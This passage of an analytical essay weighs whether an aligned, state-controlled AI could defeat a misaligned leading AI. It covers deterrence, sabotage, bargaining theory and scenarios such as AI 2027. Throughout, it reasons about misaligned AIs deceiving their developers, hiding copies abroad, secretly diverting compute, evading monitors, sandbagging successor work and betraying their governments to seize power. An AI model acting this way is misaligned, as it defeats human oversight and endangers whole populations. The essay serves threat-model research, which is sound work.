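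The leading AI might not need new factories. Hendrycks and colleagues list several "superweapons" that depend more on intelligence than on industry, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or a way of finding submarines that makes the ocean "transparent". They distinguish weapons that give one side a monopoly on power from those that let it dominate but leave the other side's nuclear deterrent intact. An AI with only the cyberweapon could black out the rival state but would still face its nuclear missiles.

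A misaligned AI in the lead also has to gain control of its own state's forces. The state's generals won't attack to serve the AI's own goals, so it would have to deceive them, take control of their weapons, or find other weapons. This could delay it longer than the scientific research would, and any time it spends on this shortens its lead.

This premise seems the weakest of the four when the lead is a few months and both states have nuclear weapons. It becomes much more plausible if the leader can find or disable those weapons without building anything large.

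### What a weaker state can still do

The quickest way for the rival state to catch up is to steal the leader's weights, at the risk of stealing its misalignment too.

It could also sabotage the leader's training. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 40%. If a rival state did the same to a leader six months ahead and kept up its own progress, it would catch up in 15 months (6 ÷ 0.4). But a leader whose research had sped up tenfold would still progress six times as fast as the rival, so the sabotage would only delay its victory.

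If sabotage failed, the rival state could strike data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could sabotage it during construction.

As a last resort, even a state with a far weaker AI can threaten nuclear war, as long as its missiles can survive a first strike and its leaders can order a launch.

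#### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* turns these options into a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Other states may not survive if one state loses control of a powerful AI, and that state can threaten them if it keeps control, so rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none should try to gain a monopoly.

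The rival could escalate step by step, beginning with espionage. It could then use bribed or blackmailed insiders to tamper with training data, or hackers to make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also suggest putting data centres far from cities and using AI inspectors to check sites without revealing their secrets.

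A rival state can sabotage the leading project without knowing whether its AI is aligned. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed, because nuclear retaliation destroys a country, whereas sabotage may only delay a project. The project's researchers keep their knowledge, and copies of the weights may survive elsewhere.

The rival also has to notice the danger in time. OpenAI found out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face six days after the attack ended, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. If research were moving at ten times its normal speed, it would advance two months in those six days. A foreign intelligence service would have less access than OpenAI had, and it would need to recognise the start of a speed-up from outside, where the data centre might just look busy.

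Even if the state noticed, its leaders might not act. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas could start a nuclear war, so they would be tempted to wait for better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb.

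Inspections and agreed warning signs would reduce these problems, and covert sabotage is much less risky than missiles. MAIM therefore seems most useful early, when the lead is modest and the leading state still controls its data centres, and less useful as an emergency measure.

#### Deterring an AI that has no country

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors. A misaligned AI in the lead could be rational and still not be deterred, because it might not value what the rival threatens to destroy.

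Suppose a surprise attack on the rival state has a 60% chance of success, and failure means that nuclear missiles destroy the leading state's cities. A president who values victory at 100, peace at 80 and the loss of the cities at −1,000 would expect −340 from attacking (60 minus 400), so she would keep the peace. A misaligned AI might also value victory at 100 but not care about the cities. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, it might value peace at only 20. It would then attack, because the expected value of attacking is 60.

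The rival could instead threaten what the AI itself depends on. A misaligned leader needs chips, electricity and, until robots can replace them, the people who maintain both. A nuclear war would probably destroy much of this, so an AI that still depended on human industry might be quite cautious. The threat weakens as the AI builds up its own supplies. It also weakens if the AI hides copies abroad, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project scenario, because the rival can't target data centres it hasn't found.

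The rival state can also use ordinary deterrence against the leading state's officials by threatening to strike unless they switch off their AI. This can work only while they are still able to switch it off. After that, a threat against their cities targets people who can't control what the AI does next. Such a threat might even help the AI, because frightened officials could give it control of more weapons.

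### When the rival is about to overtake

A war over Taiwan, like the invasion *AI 202x* considers, is the most obvious way the leading state could lose its lead in compute. In the LessWrong user's version of this case, the rival is due to overtake the leader within a year.

The change would probably be slower than that, since the chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the leading state has 16 units of compute and its rival has one, and a war stops the leading state from getting any more. The rival would catch up in four years if its compute doubled every year, or in about 21 months if its compute grew fivefold every year. To catch up within one year, it would have to multiply its compute by 16 or destroy some of the leading state's data centres.

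China would also lose chips in such a war. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that Huawei's best AI chips depend on advanced wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that China's own production won't grow quickly enough to matter by 2027. It forecasts that America will stay ahead in compute until then, even if China pools almost all of its own and America pools hardly any.

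America could lose its advantage faster by selling chips. Astral Codex Ten cites Institute for Progress projections of how much compute America and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be ten to one, and if America also allowed sales of advanced chips, it would fall to about two to one.

A rival with more compute might still fail to overtake the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he thought distilling could close the gap with Claude but would make it hard to get ahead. A rival that has relied on copying would need to make its own discoveries once it caught up.

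A misaligned leader that expects to be overtaken has a reason to attack while it is still ahead, even if its chance of success is fairly low. A deal might remove that reason. The rival state, by contrast, would do best to protect its data centres, keep its missiles safe and avoid a crisis until the new chips arrive. The chips may still come too late if the leader's research speeds up first, because a 16-fold increase in compute is only four doublings, and at the tenfold rate the leader would make four doublings in about seven weeks.

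### Narrow, moderate and overwhelming leads

The length of the lead in months matters less than what the leader can do to the rival state's defences. The ratios below are rough guesses at where the boundaries might be, and the right numbers depend on how secure the defences are.

| Lead | Leader's advantage in ability | Equivalent time at today's speed | Equivalent time at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
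| Narrow | Up to 3 times | Up to 6 months | Up to 3 weeks |
| Moderate | 3 to 1,000 times | 6 months to 3 years | 3 weeks to 4 months |
| Overwhelming | Over 1,000 times | Over 3 years | Over 4 months |

With a **narrow lead**, neither AI can disarm the other's state. The leader finds some flaws first, but the rival soon finds and repairs most of them. Chips, factories, soldiers and allies then matter more than the difference between the AIs. The leader could easily lose an open war, particularly if its own state turned against it, so it would probably hide its goals and try to gain influence at home.

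With a **moderate lead**, the misaligned AI would win most cyber conflicts. It could cut off the rival state's electricity, slow its research and mislead its commanders, but it couldn't be sure of finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher. If it can use its own state's forces, it is the more likely winner. But the rival state can still do enormous damage, and its leaders know their position may get worse every week. This could be the most dangerous size of lead for people, because both sides have reasons to strike early and neither can do so safely.

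With an **overwhelming lead**, the misaligned AI could disable the weaker AI's data centres and cut the rival government off from its missiles before anyone understood what was happening. It would almost certainly win if it wanted to, and the weaker AI's loyalty to its state would make little difference. That state's best chance would have been to act earlier.

If ability doubles every four months, a seven-month gap like the recent one between the United States and China gives the leader an advantage of about 3.4 times, near the border between narrow and moderate. A five-month gap would give 2.4 times, and a nine-month gap 4.8 times. If the leader's research sped up tenfold, the same seven months would give an advantage of about 185,000 times.

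## Whether being aligned helps or hurts an AI in a contest

The aligned rival takes orders from a government and has to keep that government's people alive. The misaligned leader takes orders from nobody, but it has to pretend to be obedient. The rival might win despite being somewhat weaker if alignment is an advantage, but it could lose even to an AI of equal strength if alignment is a handicap.

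### Copying the other side's strategy

Alignment may make no difference in a contest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a version of this view in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. For example, an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips might begin by building power stations and chip factories. An aligned AI could build the same things for its owners, who could decide later what to do with them.

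The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. The proof works only in games where an extra move never hurts.

In Christiano's example, people have 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI has 1%. People can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group can do whatever the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99% of the total.

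With a misaligned AI in the lead, the same reasoning works against people. If the leader has 75% of the resources and the rival 25%, the leader can split its resources into three parts the size of the rival's, use each part as the rival does, and expect to keep its 75%. It might get more by using the three parts together, and the rival can't copy a strategy that needs three times its resources. If alignment made no difference, the rival could therefore expect at most a quarter of the world, or a one in four chance of winning all of it.

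Christiano also lists ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that alignment may be difficult. If people can build very capable AIs but can't align them, they can't copy the strategy "build a more capable AI". The rival's makers have aligned only an AI weaker than the leader. A reply to the post adds that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and a weaker AI might not understand the leader's. Some strategies also work only for whoever uses them first. For example, if the leader disables the rival's data centres, the rival can't do the same in return.

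An aligned AI also has to protect the people it serves, and people are fragile. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a plague that would do it no harm. But machines depend on power grids and chip factories, so they could be more vulnerable than people to other kinds of attack.

Another weakness of an AI that wants whatever its owner wants is that an enemy can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. This is a serious problem if the weaker AI takes orders from a president and a few advisers. The misaligned AI could spend months feeding them false intelligence, but the weaker AI has no one comparable to deceive, because nobody gives the misaligned AI its goals.

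Finally, people want things besides influence over the distant future. If the rival state spends half of its 25% on pensions, hospitals and other present needs, only 12.5% is left to compete with the leader's 75%. Its share of the future then falls from 25% to about 14% (12.5 ÷ 87.5).

These exceptions mostly favour the leader, but the leader can't copy all of the rival's strategies either. For example, it can't invite inspectors to read its private plans.

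### Truth and human support

The AI Futures Project scenario in which Agent-4 resists shutdown ends with a commentary by its main author on the advantages of aligned and misaligned AIs. He thinks truth and human support help the aligned one.

He argues that "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do". A loyal AI can hand over all its records and they'll agree with one another, but a schemer has to make its faked records agree both with one another and with events it didn't control.

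But finding the holes takes time, and the contest may end first. In the scenario, the Chinese experts who study the American tests of Agent-4 and Elara-3 rely on Deep-1, which is secretly Agent-4's partner. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the more deeply aligned of the two. A reader of the scenario doubted that even clear evidence would help, because Agent-4's misalignment would make headlines for a day and then people would move on.

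The rival has a harder task than Elara-3, which had to convince its own government. The rival has to convince officials in the leading state that their best AI is deceiving them, and they have reason to doubt even a true warning from an AI that works for their enemy. They have more reason to doubt it if its government has also used it to fake videos and troop movements. Permission to deceive therefore gives the rival another weapon but makes this warning, the most valuable true statement it can make, harder to believe. It would do better to offer evidence that officials can check themselves, such as the location of an unauthorised copy of the leading AI in one of their own data centres.

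Deceiving foreigners could also cause trouble at home. The commentary suggests that honesty in one model helps developers keep the next one honest, because the model tells them when its behaviour starts to drift. A state that trains its AI to lie to foreigners has to make sure the AI doesn't also learn to lie to its own engineers.

The other advantage is human support. If people correctly identify which AI is aligned, the misaligned AI faces both the aligned AI and the people. In the scenario, Elara-3 starts out less capable than Agent-4, but this support gets it most of OpenBrain's chips, and it overtakes both Agent-4 and Deep-2. It still doesn't defeat them, and it accepts a deal that leaves them three quarters of space.

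People may distrust the aligned AI, though, or support the misaligned one. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists people's lack of trust in good AGIs among the reasons those AGIs would often fail to protect anyone. Foreigners will also help an AI that serves a particular state only if they prefer that state's victory to the misaligned AI's. If the state threatens its neighbours, they may refuse to help it even against an AI that threatens everyone.

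Until someone exposes the misaligned AI, it has human support too, because its engineers, generals and voters all think it's working for them. The aligned rival benefits from human support mainly after it has convinced people that the leading AI is misaligned.

### Readiness to do harm and freedom to act

According to the same commentary, misaligned AIs benefit from being willing to do harm where attack is easier than defence. Developers train aligned AIs to avoid harm, but a misaligned AI can look for fields that favour the attacker and concentrate on them. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have taken over in this way if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them.

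*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* states the problem as a "single domain theorem". If the attacker can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defences in every other field are useless. For example, a defender with a 90% chance of holding each of five such fields has only a 59% chance of holding them all (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The post rates biology as already strongly favouring the attacker.

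The usual answer is several layers of defence. If three independent layers each miss one attack in five, fewer than 1% of attacks get past all three (0.2<sup>3</sup>). But an intelligent attacker would look for a flaw that the layers share, or for a field that nobody has protected.

If the rival's state allows it to attack, much of this handicap disappears when the targets are machines. In a cyberwar that favours the attacker, the leader's data centres and power supply are vulnerable too. The rival would still be handicapped in biological war. Its rulers could order it to release a plague, but that might kill the people it's supposed to protect, so the threat is less credible than one from an AI that doesn't care about anyone.

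The last consideration is the freedom to act without permission. In the scenario, Agent-4 helps criminal gangs so that frightened governments will hire it to fight crime. Elara-3 wouldn't consider such a plan, or would ask its makers first. Asking takes time, and an AI that works at 60 times human speed loses two and a half days of work during an hour's meeting.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that the law also restricts a defensive AI, because its owners are liable for what it does. An enemy AI can break into servers and hire people with stolen money. How much the law restricts the defender depends on which organisation it belongs to:

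- A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few rights beyond them.
- The police can act only inside the country and only after someone breaks the law.
- An army can act abroad, but normally not against its own citizens, and its actions can start a war.
- A security service can work in secret and sometimes outside the law, though discovery may also lead to escalation.
- A "sovereign" AI, which takes over the functions of a state, can do anything that the constitution allows.

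The rival would probably belong to one of the last three, so it would have far more freedom than the AIs that companies sell to the public. Its rulers could give it more by changing the law. But it would still have to obey them, and waiting for orders can be slow even when nothing is illegal. The government could save time by giving standing orders, such as to disable any data centre that attacks one of its own, but then a false alarm could start a war.

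Byrnes thinks only extreme measures might work, and one he considers is a friendly AI that people can't correct. Such an AI wouldn't lose time asking for permission, but the government couldn't overrule it, so it wouldn't be aligned to its state.

Obeying the law also helps the rival, because it can get money, staff, public credibility and help from other authorities without stealing or deceiving. A misaligned leader has these things only as long as it keeps up the pretence of being aligned.

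### Hiding from its own state

Suppose the leading state has 16 units of compute and the rival state has one, but the leading state's misaligned AI can divert only 5% of its state's compute without anyone noticing. That AI then has 0.8 units for its private projects, while the rival's aligned AI can use a whole unit openly.

The need for secrecy gives the rival little protection from an attack that the leading state wants. If officials order the leading AI to hack the rival's data centres, it can do so openly and use all 16 units. But it has to hide when it puts back doors in its own state's drones or makes copies that its developers don't know about, which makes it harder for the AI to take control of its own state after the war.

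Each secret action also risks detection. If officials have a 1% chance of catching each one, the leader has only about a 13% chance of getting through 200 of them unnoticed (0.99<sup>200</sup>). *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives the example of LogiCore-7, an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then hides copies of itself, claiming to be making the network more reliable. Monitors outside the company notice strange traffic to warehouse control systems and far more computing than the job needs, and operators isolate the AI before it can spread further.

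The story assumes that the monitors are good and that somebody acts on what they find. OpenAI didn't notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until it was over, even though the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. A capable AI in the lead might also run the monitoring itself. In that case, the rival state's intelligence service might be the only one looking for the evidence, and officials in the leading state would have good reason to distrust that service.

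### A successor the leader can't trust

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in about a month and is willing to hand it power. Gatlen, responding to the scenario, finds this implausible. A misaligned AI has the same problem its makers had, because its successor may not share its goals. It might therefore hold back, either by writing worse code than it can or by deliberately letting a fault into the new model and then recommending a long investigation of it.

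Gatlen gives a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align its successor well enough in a month, and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had. If it didn't believe so, he gives a 58.2% chance that it would delay the work by three months or more. Multiplying that by the 78.7% chance that it wouldn't believe so gives about a 46% chance of a long delay. Gatlen says the numbers are intuitions, so the decimals mean nothing, but even a roughly one-in-two chance would be important because a three-month delay would halve a six-month lead.

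The rival's progress could lead the leader to build a successor sooner. If the leader expects to lose its place anyway, it may choose to be replaced by a successor that shares some of its goals rather than be defeated by an AI that shares none. If the successor turns out to have different goals, the old leader loses, but the rival is no better off, because it now faces a stronger misaligned AI.

The leader might also avoid the problem by running more copies of itself, or by improving itself in small steps and checking after each one that its goals haven't changed. Its developers may also ask it to work on alignment, and it could then appear to do its job while studying how to make a successor loyal to itself.

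The rival's makers also need a successor they can trust. But they can work on the problem openly, with as many people and chips as their government will pay for, and their current AI can help without hiding anything.

### The price of safety

Safety work uses computing that could otherwise make the AI more capable. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Elaris at first spends 7% of its compute on safety and OpenBrain spends 3%. If progress is proportional to the remaining compute, Elaris moves at about 96% of OpenBrain's speed (93 ÷ 97) and falls about a week behind over six months. If Elaris spent 20%, as it does later, it would fall about a month behind.

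A month could decide a close race, but it's short compared with the seven months that have recently separated American and Chinese models. A careful developer may be set back more by the methods it gives up, as when Elaris at first kept its model's reasoning in readable text.

Some of the money spent on alignment is recovered by avoiding failures that would take an AI out of use. After the hospital deaths in the scenario, NeuroMorph has to take Neuro-2 off the market at once. A rival state would also have to withdraw an AI that killed its own soldiers by mistake, and the state might be slow to trust the next one with weapons.

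### The argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, made a more general argument in 2023 that aligned AIs will lose. Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and they pass on the traits that helped them. Competing AIs meet these conditions, since companies build many models, drop the unsuccessful ones and copy the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects the AIs that last to be selfish too. An AI willing to break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that always obeys it.

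In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give the main reply. They accept that AIs meet the three conditions but point out that dogs do too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. The result depends on who does the selecting, and at present people decide which AIs to develop, release or discard.

This reply is less comforting in a war. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AIs for being lethal, as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, so "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". A rival state would want an AI that obeys it and is dangerous to others. If selection works as Boudry and Friederich describe, it could produce such an AI, which need not be any gentler than a selfish one.

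A selfish AI could also fake obedience so that people keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich agree that it would, but say this assumes the selfishness the argument is meant to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, AIs would have to become a little more selfish in each generation without their designers noticing and correcting it. The misaligned leader doesn't need to have developed this way, because training could have given it the wrong goals directly.

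In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment selects them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in an article on the paper, says that AIs could pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, so they wouldn't have to wait for lucky mutations as animals do. The researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

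In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that today's AIs are still fully domesticated. He thinks they have no drives of their own, and that when a language model appears to deceive people, it has nothing to gain from doing so. He also rejects the other common route to selfish AI, instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says this idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

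The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for Boudry and Friederich's warning that domesticated AIs can be dangerous than for the claim that there is no longer a line between domesticated and feral AI. One of Boudry's readers replied that the attack proved the latter, but OpenAI had launched those agents, and they weren't reproducing on their own.

Hendrycks's argument is little help in predicting who would win a months-long contest between two AIs, because selection works on populations over many generations. It becomes relevant if the leader spreads copies of itself around the world, as Agent-4 does, and different versions start competing for computers. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger. Boudry adds that people would need domesticated AIs to hunt down the unsupervised ones, which would give the rival a role that most governments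 could support.

### What changes as the lead widens

Most of these considerations matter more or less depending on how far ahead the leader is.

| Consideration | Which AI it favours | As the lead widens | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Rival | Fades | The leader gets better at faking evidence, and people have less time to check it |
| Human support | Rival, once people know about the leader | Fades | Machines can replace more of the people whom the leader needs |
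| The leader's need to hide | Rival | Fades | Officials become less able to find its secret work or stop it |
| The leader's distrust of its successor | Rival | Fades | The leader can afford to wait |
| The rival's spending on safety | Leader | Fades | A month's delay matters little to an AI that is already far behind |
| Readiness to do harm | Leader | Grows | The leader finds more fields in which the rival has no defence |
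| Freedom to act without permission | Leader | Grows | The faster the leader works, the more it can do while the rival waits for an answer |
| Strategies the rival can't copy | Leader | Grows | The rival understands less of what the leader is doing |

The aligned AI's advantages all fade, so being aligned helps it most when the lead is narrow. If it is narrow, the state could remove much of the leader's advantage by letting its AI attack and giving it standing orders. Exposing the leader might then decide the contest.

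The leading state's control over its own data centres can matter as much as the size of the lead. An AI that is a year ahead but still runs on machines its government can switch off could lose everything if officials see convincing evidence against it. An AI only three months ahead might already have hidden copies abroad, in which case the same evidence would come too late to stop it.

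## When the two AIs would fight and when they would make a deal

An AI that expects to win a war may still prefer not to fight one. Fighting destroys chips, factories and power stations that the winner could have used, so both sides might do better by agreeing to roughly the division that a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders who understand this sometimes fight anyway. He was writing about states, but his argument applies to any two parties that have goals and weigh losses against gains.

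### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose everything the two AIs are contesting is worth 1. If they fight, the leader wins all of it with probability *p*, and war damage takes *c*<sub>1</sub> from the leader and *c*<sub>2</sub> from the rival. The leader can expect *p* − *c*<sub>1</sub> from fighting, and the rival 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>2</sub>. If they make peace and the leader takes a share *x*, the rival keeps 1 − *x*. Both prefer peace when *x* is between *p* − *c*<sub>1</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>2</sub>.

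If *p* is 0.7 and each side's losses from war are 0.1, both sides prefer any deal that gives the leader between 0.6 and 0.8, as in the earlier example with 100 units. The width of that range is the sum of the two sides' losses, so some deal exists whenever war would cause any losses. A stronger leader gets better terms, but a deal is still possible. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.

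A malicious AI could be an exception, because Fearon's argument assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake. If such an AI gained 0.2 on balance from the suffering in a war, it would want at least 0.9 (0.7 + 0.2) to keep the peace, but the rival would give up at most 0.8.

Fearon finds three things that can keep rational opponents from reaching a deal. They may hide how strong or determined they are, they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide. For two AIs in a race, the inability to commit is probably the most serious obstacle, because their relative strength can change quickly.

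### A lead that keeps growing

Suppose both sides know that the leader's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.95. The leader can then expect 0.85 from a war (0.95 − 0.1) and won't accept less in peace, so the rival can get at most 0.15. The rival can expect 0.2 (1 − 0.7 − 0.1) if it fights now, so it attacks early, even though both sides know war is wasteful. The leader could promise to keep to today's terms, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

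In general, the rival has a reason to attack early if the leader's chance of winning will rise by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the rise is 0.25 and the combined losses are 0.2. If the leader's chance rose only to 0.85, the rival could still get up to 0.25 in peace, so a deal would be possible.

The same rule applies to a leader that is about to be overtaken, as in the LessWrong user's version of this case. If the leader's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.7 to 0.4, it can later get at most 0.5 in peace, while a war now is worth 0.6 to it, so it attacks early.

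Fearon points out that a side whose power is growing doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions for peace. But the concessions it can make are limited. Suppose the two sides divide the world's output every month, the leader's jump in power is a month away, and a war now would be worth 0.2 of each month's output to the rival. The leader could offer the rival all of the first month's output, which is 0.8 more than the rival would get from war. After that the rival would get at most 0.15 a month, 0.05 less than from war, so the extra 0.8 would offset its losses for only 16 months.

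*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that large, rapid changes in power cause this problem even when neither side has secrets. Bargaining must waste something if the amount one side could secure for itself changes more in one period than the two sides save by cooperating. If the leader's chance of winning rose by 0.01 a month, the leader could compensate the rival for each small loss as it happened. A tenfold speed-up in research could compress two years of such changes into about ten weeks, which might leave too little time to negotiate compensation.

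An advantage for whoever attacks first can also rule out a deal. Suppose striking first raises an AI's chance of winning by 0.15. The leader could then expect 0.75 from striking first (0.85 − 0.1) and the rival 0.35 (0.45 − 0.1). A deal would have to give them at least 1.1 in total, but there is only 1 to divide. Cyberweapons may create an advantage like this, because a flaw in the enemy's software is useful only until the enemy repairs it.

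In another paper, Fearon describes how a state that gives up territory can make its opponent stronger and so invite larger demands. Likewise, if the rival state gave up a fifth of its data centres in exchange for peace, the leader could use their chips to improve itself and then demand the rest. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that give their owner power. The rival would therefore do better to offer something that can't help the leader soon, such as rights to distant galaxies.

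### What each side doesn't know

Suppose the leader knows its chance of winning is 0.8, but the rival believes it is 0.5. The leader will want a share of at least 0.7, and the rival will give up at most 0.6, so they can't agree. The leader could try to prove its strength by revealing a flaw in the rival's missile defences, but the rival would repair the flaw. If the leader only claimed to have found one, the rival would suspect a bluff, since a weaker leader would claim the same thing.

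Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. He considers AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and there are no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from. Weapons that kill people may do nothing to machines. People may also be overconfident, and an official who thinks AIs will always be docile tools may see no need to bargain with one.

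Two AIs would probably judge each other better than a person would judge either of them, because they run on similar hardware and could each simulate the war thousands of times. But the weaker AI's government decides whether to accept a deal, and an AI that follows instructions can't stop a president from overruling it and acting on a worse estimate.

To offer a deal, the misaligned AI has to reveal another secret, which is that it's negotiating for itself and its government doesn't control it. The rival could then tell that government. The rival's officials might also think the offer was a trick by the leading state's intelligence services. So the misaligned AI might avoid talks until it had enough copies elsewhere to survive exposure, even if there were a deal both sides would like.

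### Earth, space and prizes that can't be divided

Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. States usually bargain over several things at once, so the side that gives up one thing can receive another. They can also take turns or draw lots. *War as a commitment problem*, adambrown.info's notes on Powell's work, explains why two sides could still make a deal over a prize that can't be divided. They could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would and avoid the losses from fighting, but it would be hard to get the loser to accept the result.

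Gatlen imagines such a lottery between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI from *AI 2027*. In his example, a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese AI in control. They could instead agree to a draw with an 80% chance of deleting the Chinese AI and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5, which would double each AI's chance of winning. But somebody has to carry out the deletion, and an AI that can delete its opponent after the draw could also do it before. Gatlen notes that no stronger third party exists to enforce the result.

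The leader and the rival may not need a lottery, because they may want different things. Suppose the leader values space at 99 and the Earth at 1, while the rival state values the Earth and its own survival at 90 and space at 10. If the leader takes space and the state takes the Earth, the leader gets 99 and the state gets 90. If they fight instead, with *p* at 0.7 and each side losing 10 from the fighting, the leader can expect only 60 and the state only 20.

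Such a deal can also survive a large change in power. Even if the leader were certain to win, a war in which it lost 10 would leave it with 90, less than the 99 it gets from peace. It would break the deal only once it would lose less in a war than the Earth was worth to it.

That could happen, though. As the leader's advantage grows, it would lose less by fighting, and if it could take the Earth with almost no losses, even a slight desire for it would be reason enough to fight. The Earth is also more valuable at the start, because an AI needs mines, factories and launch sites there before it can use anything in space. If the leader leaves people alone, they might build another AI to compete with it, so a leader that wanted only the stars might still insist on controlling every advanced chip factory on Earth. The deal is harder still if the leader wants the Earth itself, as the Angels of *AI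 202x* do.

### The side with more to lose concedes more

Suppose the rival state would suffer more in a war, so that its cost is 0.3 instead of 0.1. If the leader's chance of winning, *p*, is still 0.7, the rival's expected payoff from fighting is zero. The possible deals now give the leader between 0.6 and 1. If the two sides settle on the midpoint, the leader gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, because its rival has more to lose from war.

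A dislike of gambling has a similar effect. A government might prefer a certain tenth of the world to a 30% chance of keeping all of it, since losing could mean the death of the whole population. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to judging a gamble by its average result. They expect to become irrelevant if they merely survive, and they want to own galaxies so much that they will risk destruction for the chance. This is partly why Elara-3 settles for only 25% of space.

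The leading state's people may fear war just as much, but their fear doesn't affect the decision if the AI makes it. Fearon mentions wars that leaders start because other people will suffer the harm, though he leaves such wars out of his analysis. A government that counted its dead citizens might put the cost of war at 0.5 and accept any share above 0.2. A misaligned AI that counted only its lost data centres might put the cost at 0.1 and refuse anything below 0.6.

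The rival state could improve its position by ordering its AI in advance to refuse any deal worth less than some minimum. If the leading AI believes the order, it has to offer at least that much to get a deal. But if it doesn't believe the order, the order could start the war the state wanted to avoid.

### Which state the leader would sacrifice

The LessWrong user suggested one outcome in which the American AI deposes its own government and leaves the Earth to the Chinese AI. This could happen because a misaligned AI has no loyalty to its own country. It has a reason to make concessions to the rival state, which can hurt it, and much less reason to make them to its own state once it no longer depends on that state.

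The AI Futures Project scenario has a version of this with the countries reversed, in which Deep-2 and Agent-4 sell out the governments that host them. A misaligned American AI could do the same to Washington, for example by switching off American air defences during a Chinese attack in return for a share of outer space.

The leading AI would sacrifice its own state if it expected to gain more from a deal with the rival than from staying on its state's side. If it stays, it has to win the war and then take power from its own government. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning the war and then an 80% chance of taking power, which gives it a 56% chance overall. If all the long-run resources are worth 1, staying is worth 0.46 after subtracting 0.1 for losses. Now suppose the rival offers 60% of those resources, and the leader thinks there is a 90% chance that the plan works and the rival keeps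 its word. The offer is worth 0.54, so the leader takes it.

If the leader had a 95% chance of winning the war, staying with its own state would be worth 0.66, and it would turn the offer down. A deal at the leading state's expense is therefore most likely when the lead is narrow or moderate. If the lead is overwhelming, the leader doesn't need the rival's permission, and both states survive only if the leader cares about people or doesn't think the Earth is worth taking.

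The leader also needs somewhere else to run. While it depends on its own state's data centres, officials can switch it off, so betraying them is dangerous. The rival state could host it, but this would put a stronger, misaligned AI inside the rival's networks. A rival that remembered how Agent-4 used its time at DeepCent would probably refuse.

A rival state could also ask the leader to spare the people of the leading state. It might do so out of decency, or because it wanted their trade or feared fallout. The leading state's people would then depend on a foreign government to speak for them, in talks they might not know about.

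### Ways to make a deal hold

An agreement between the two AIs will last only if the stronger one has a reason to keep it. The AI Futures Project summarises the best policy for each of two untrustworthy partners as "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power".

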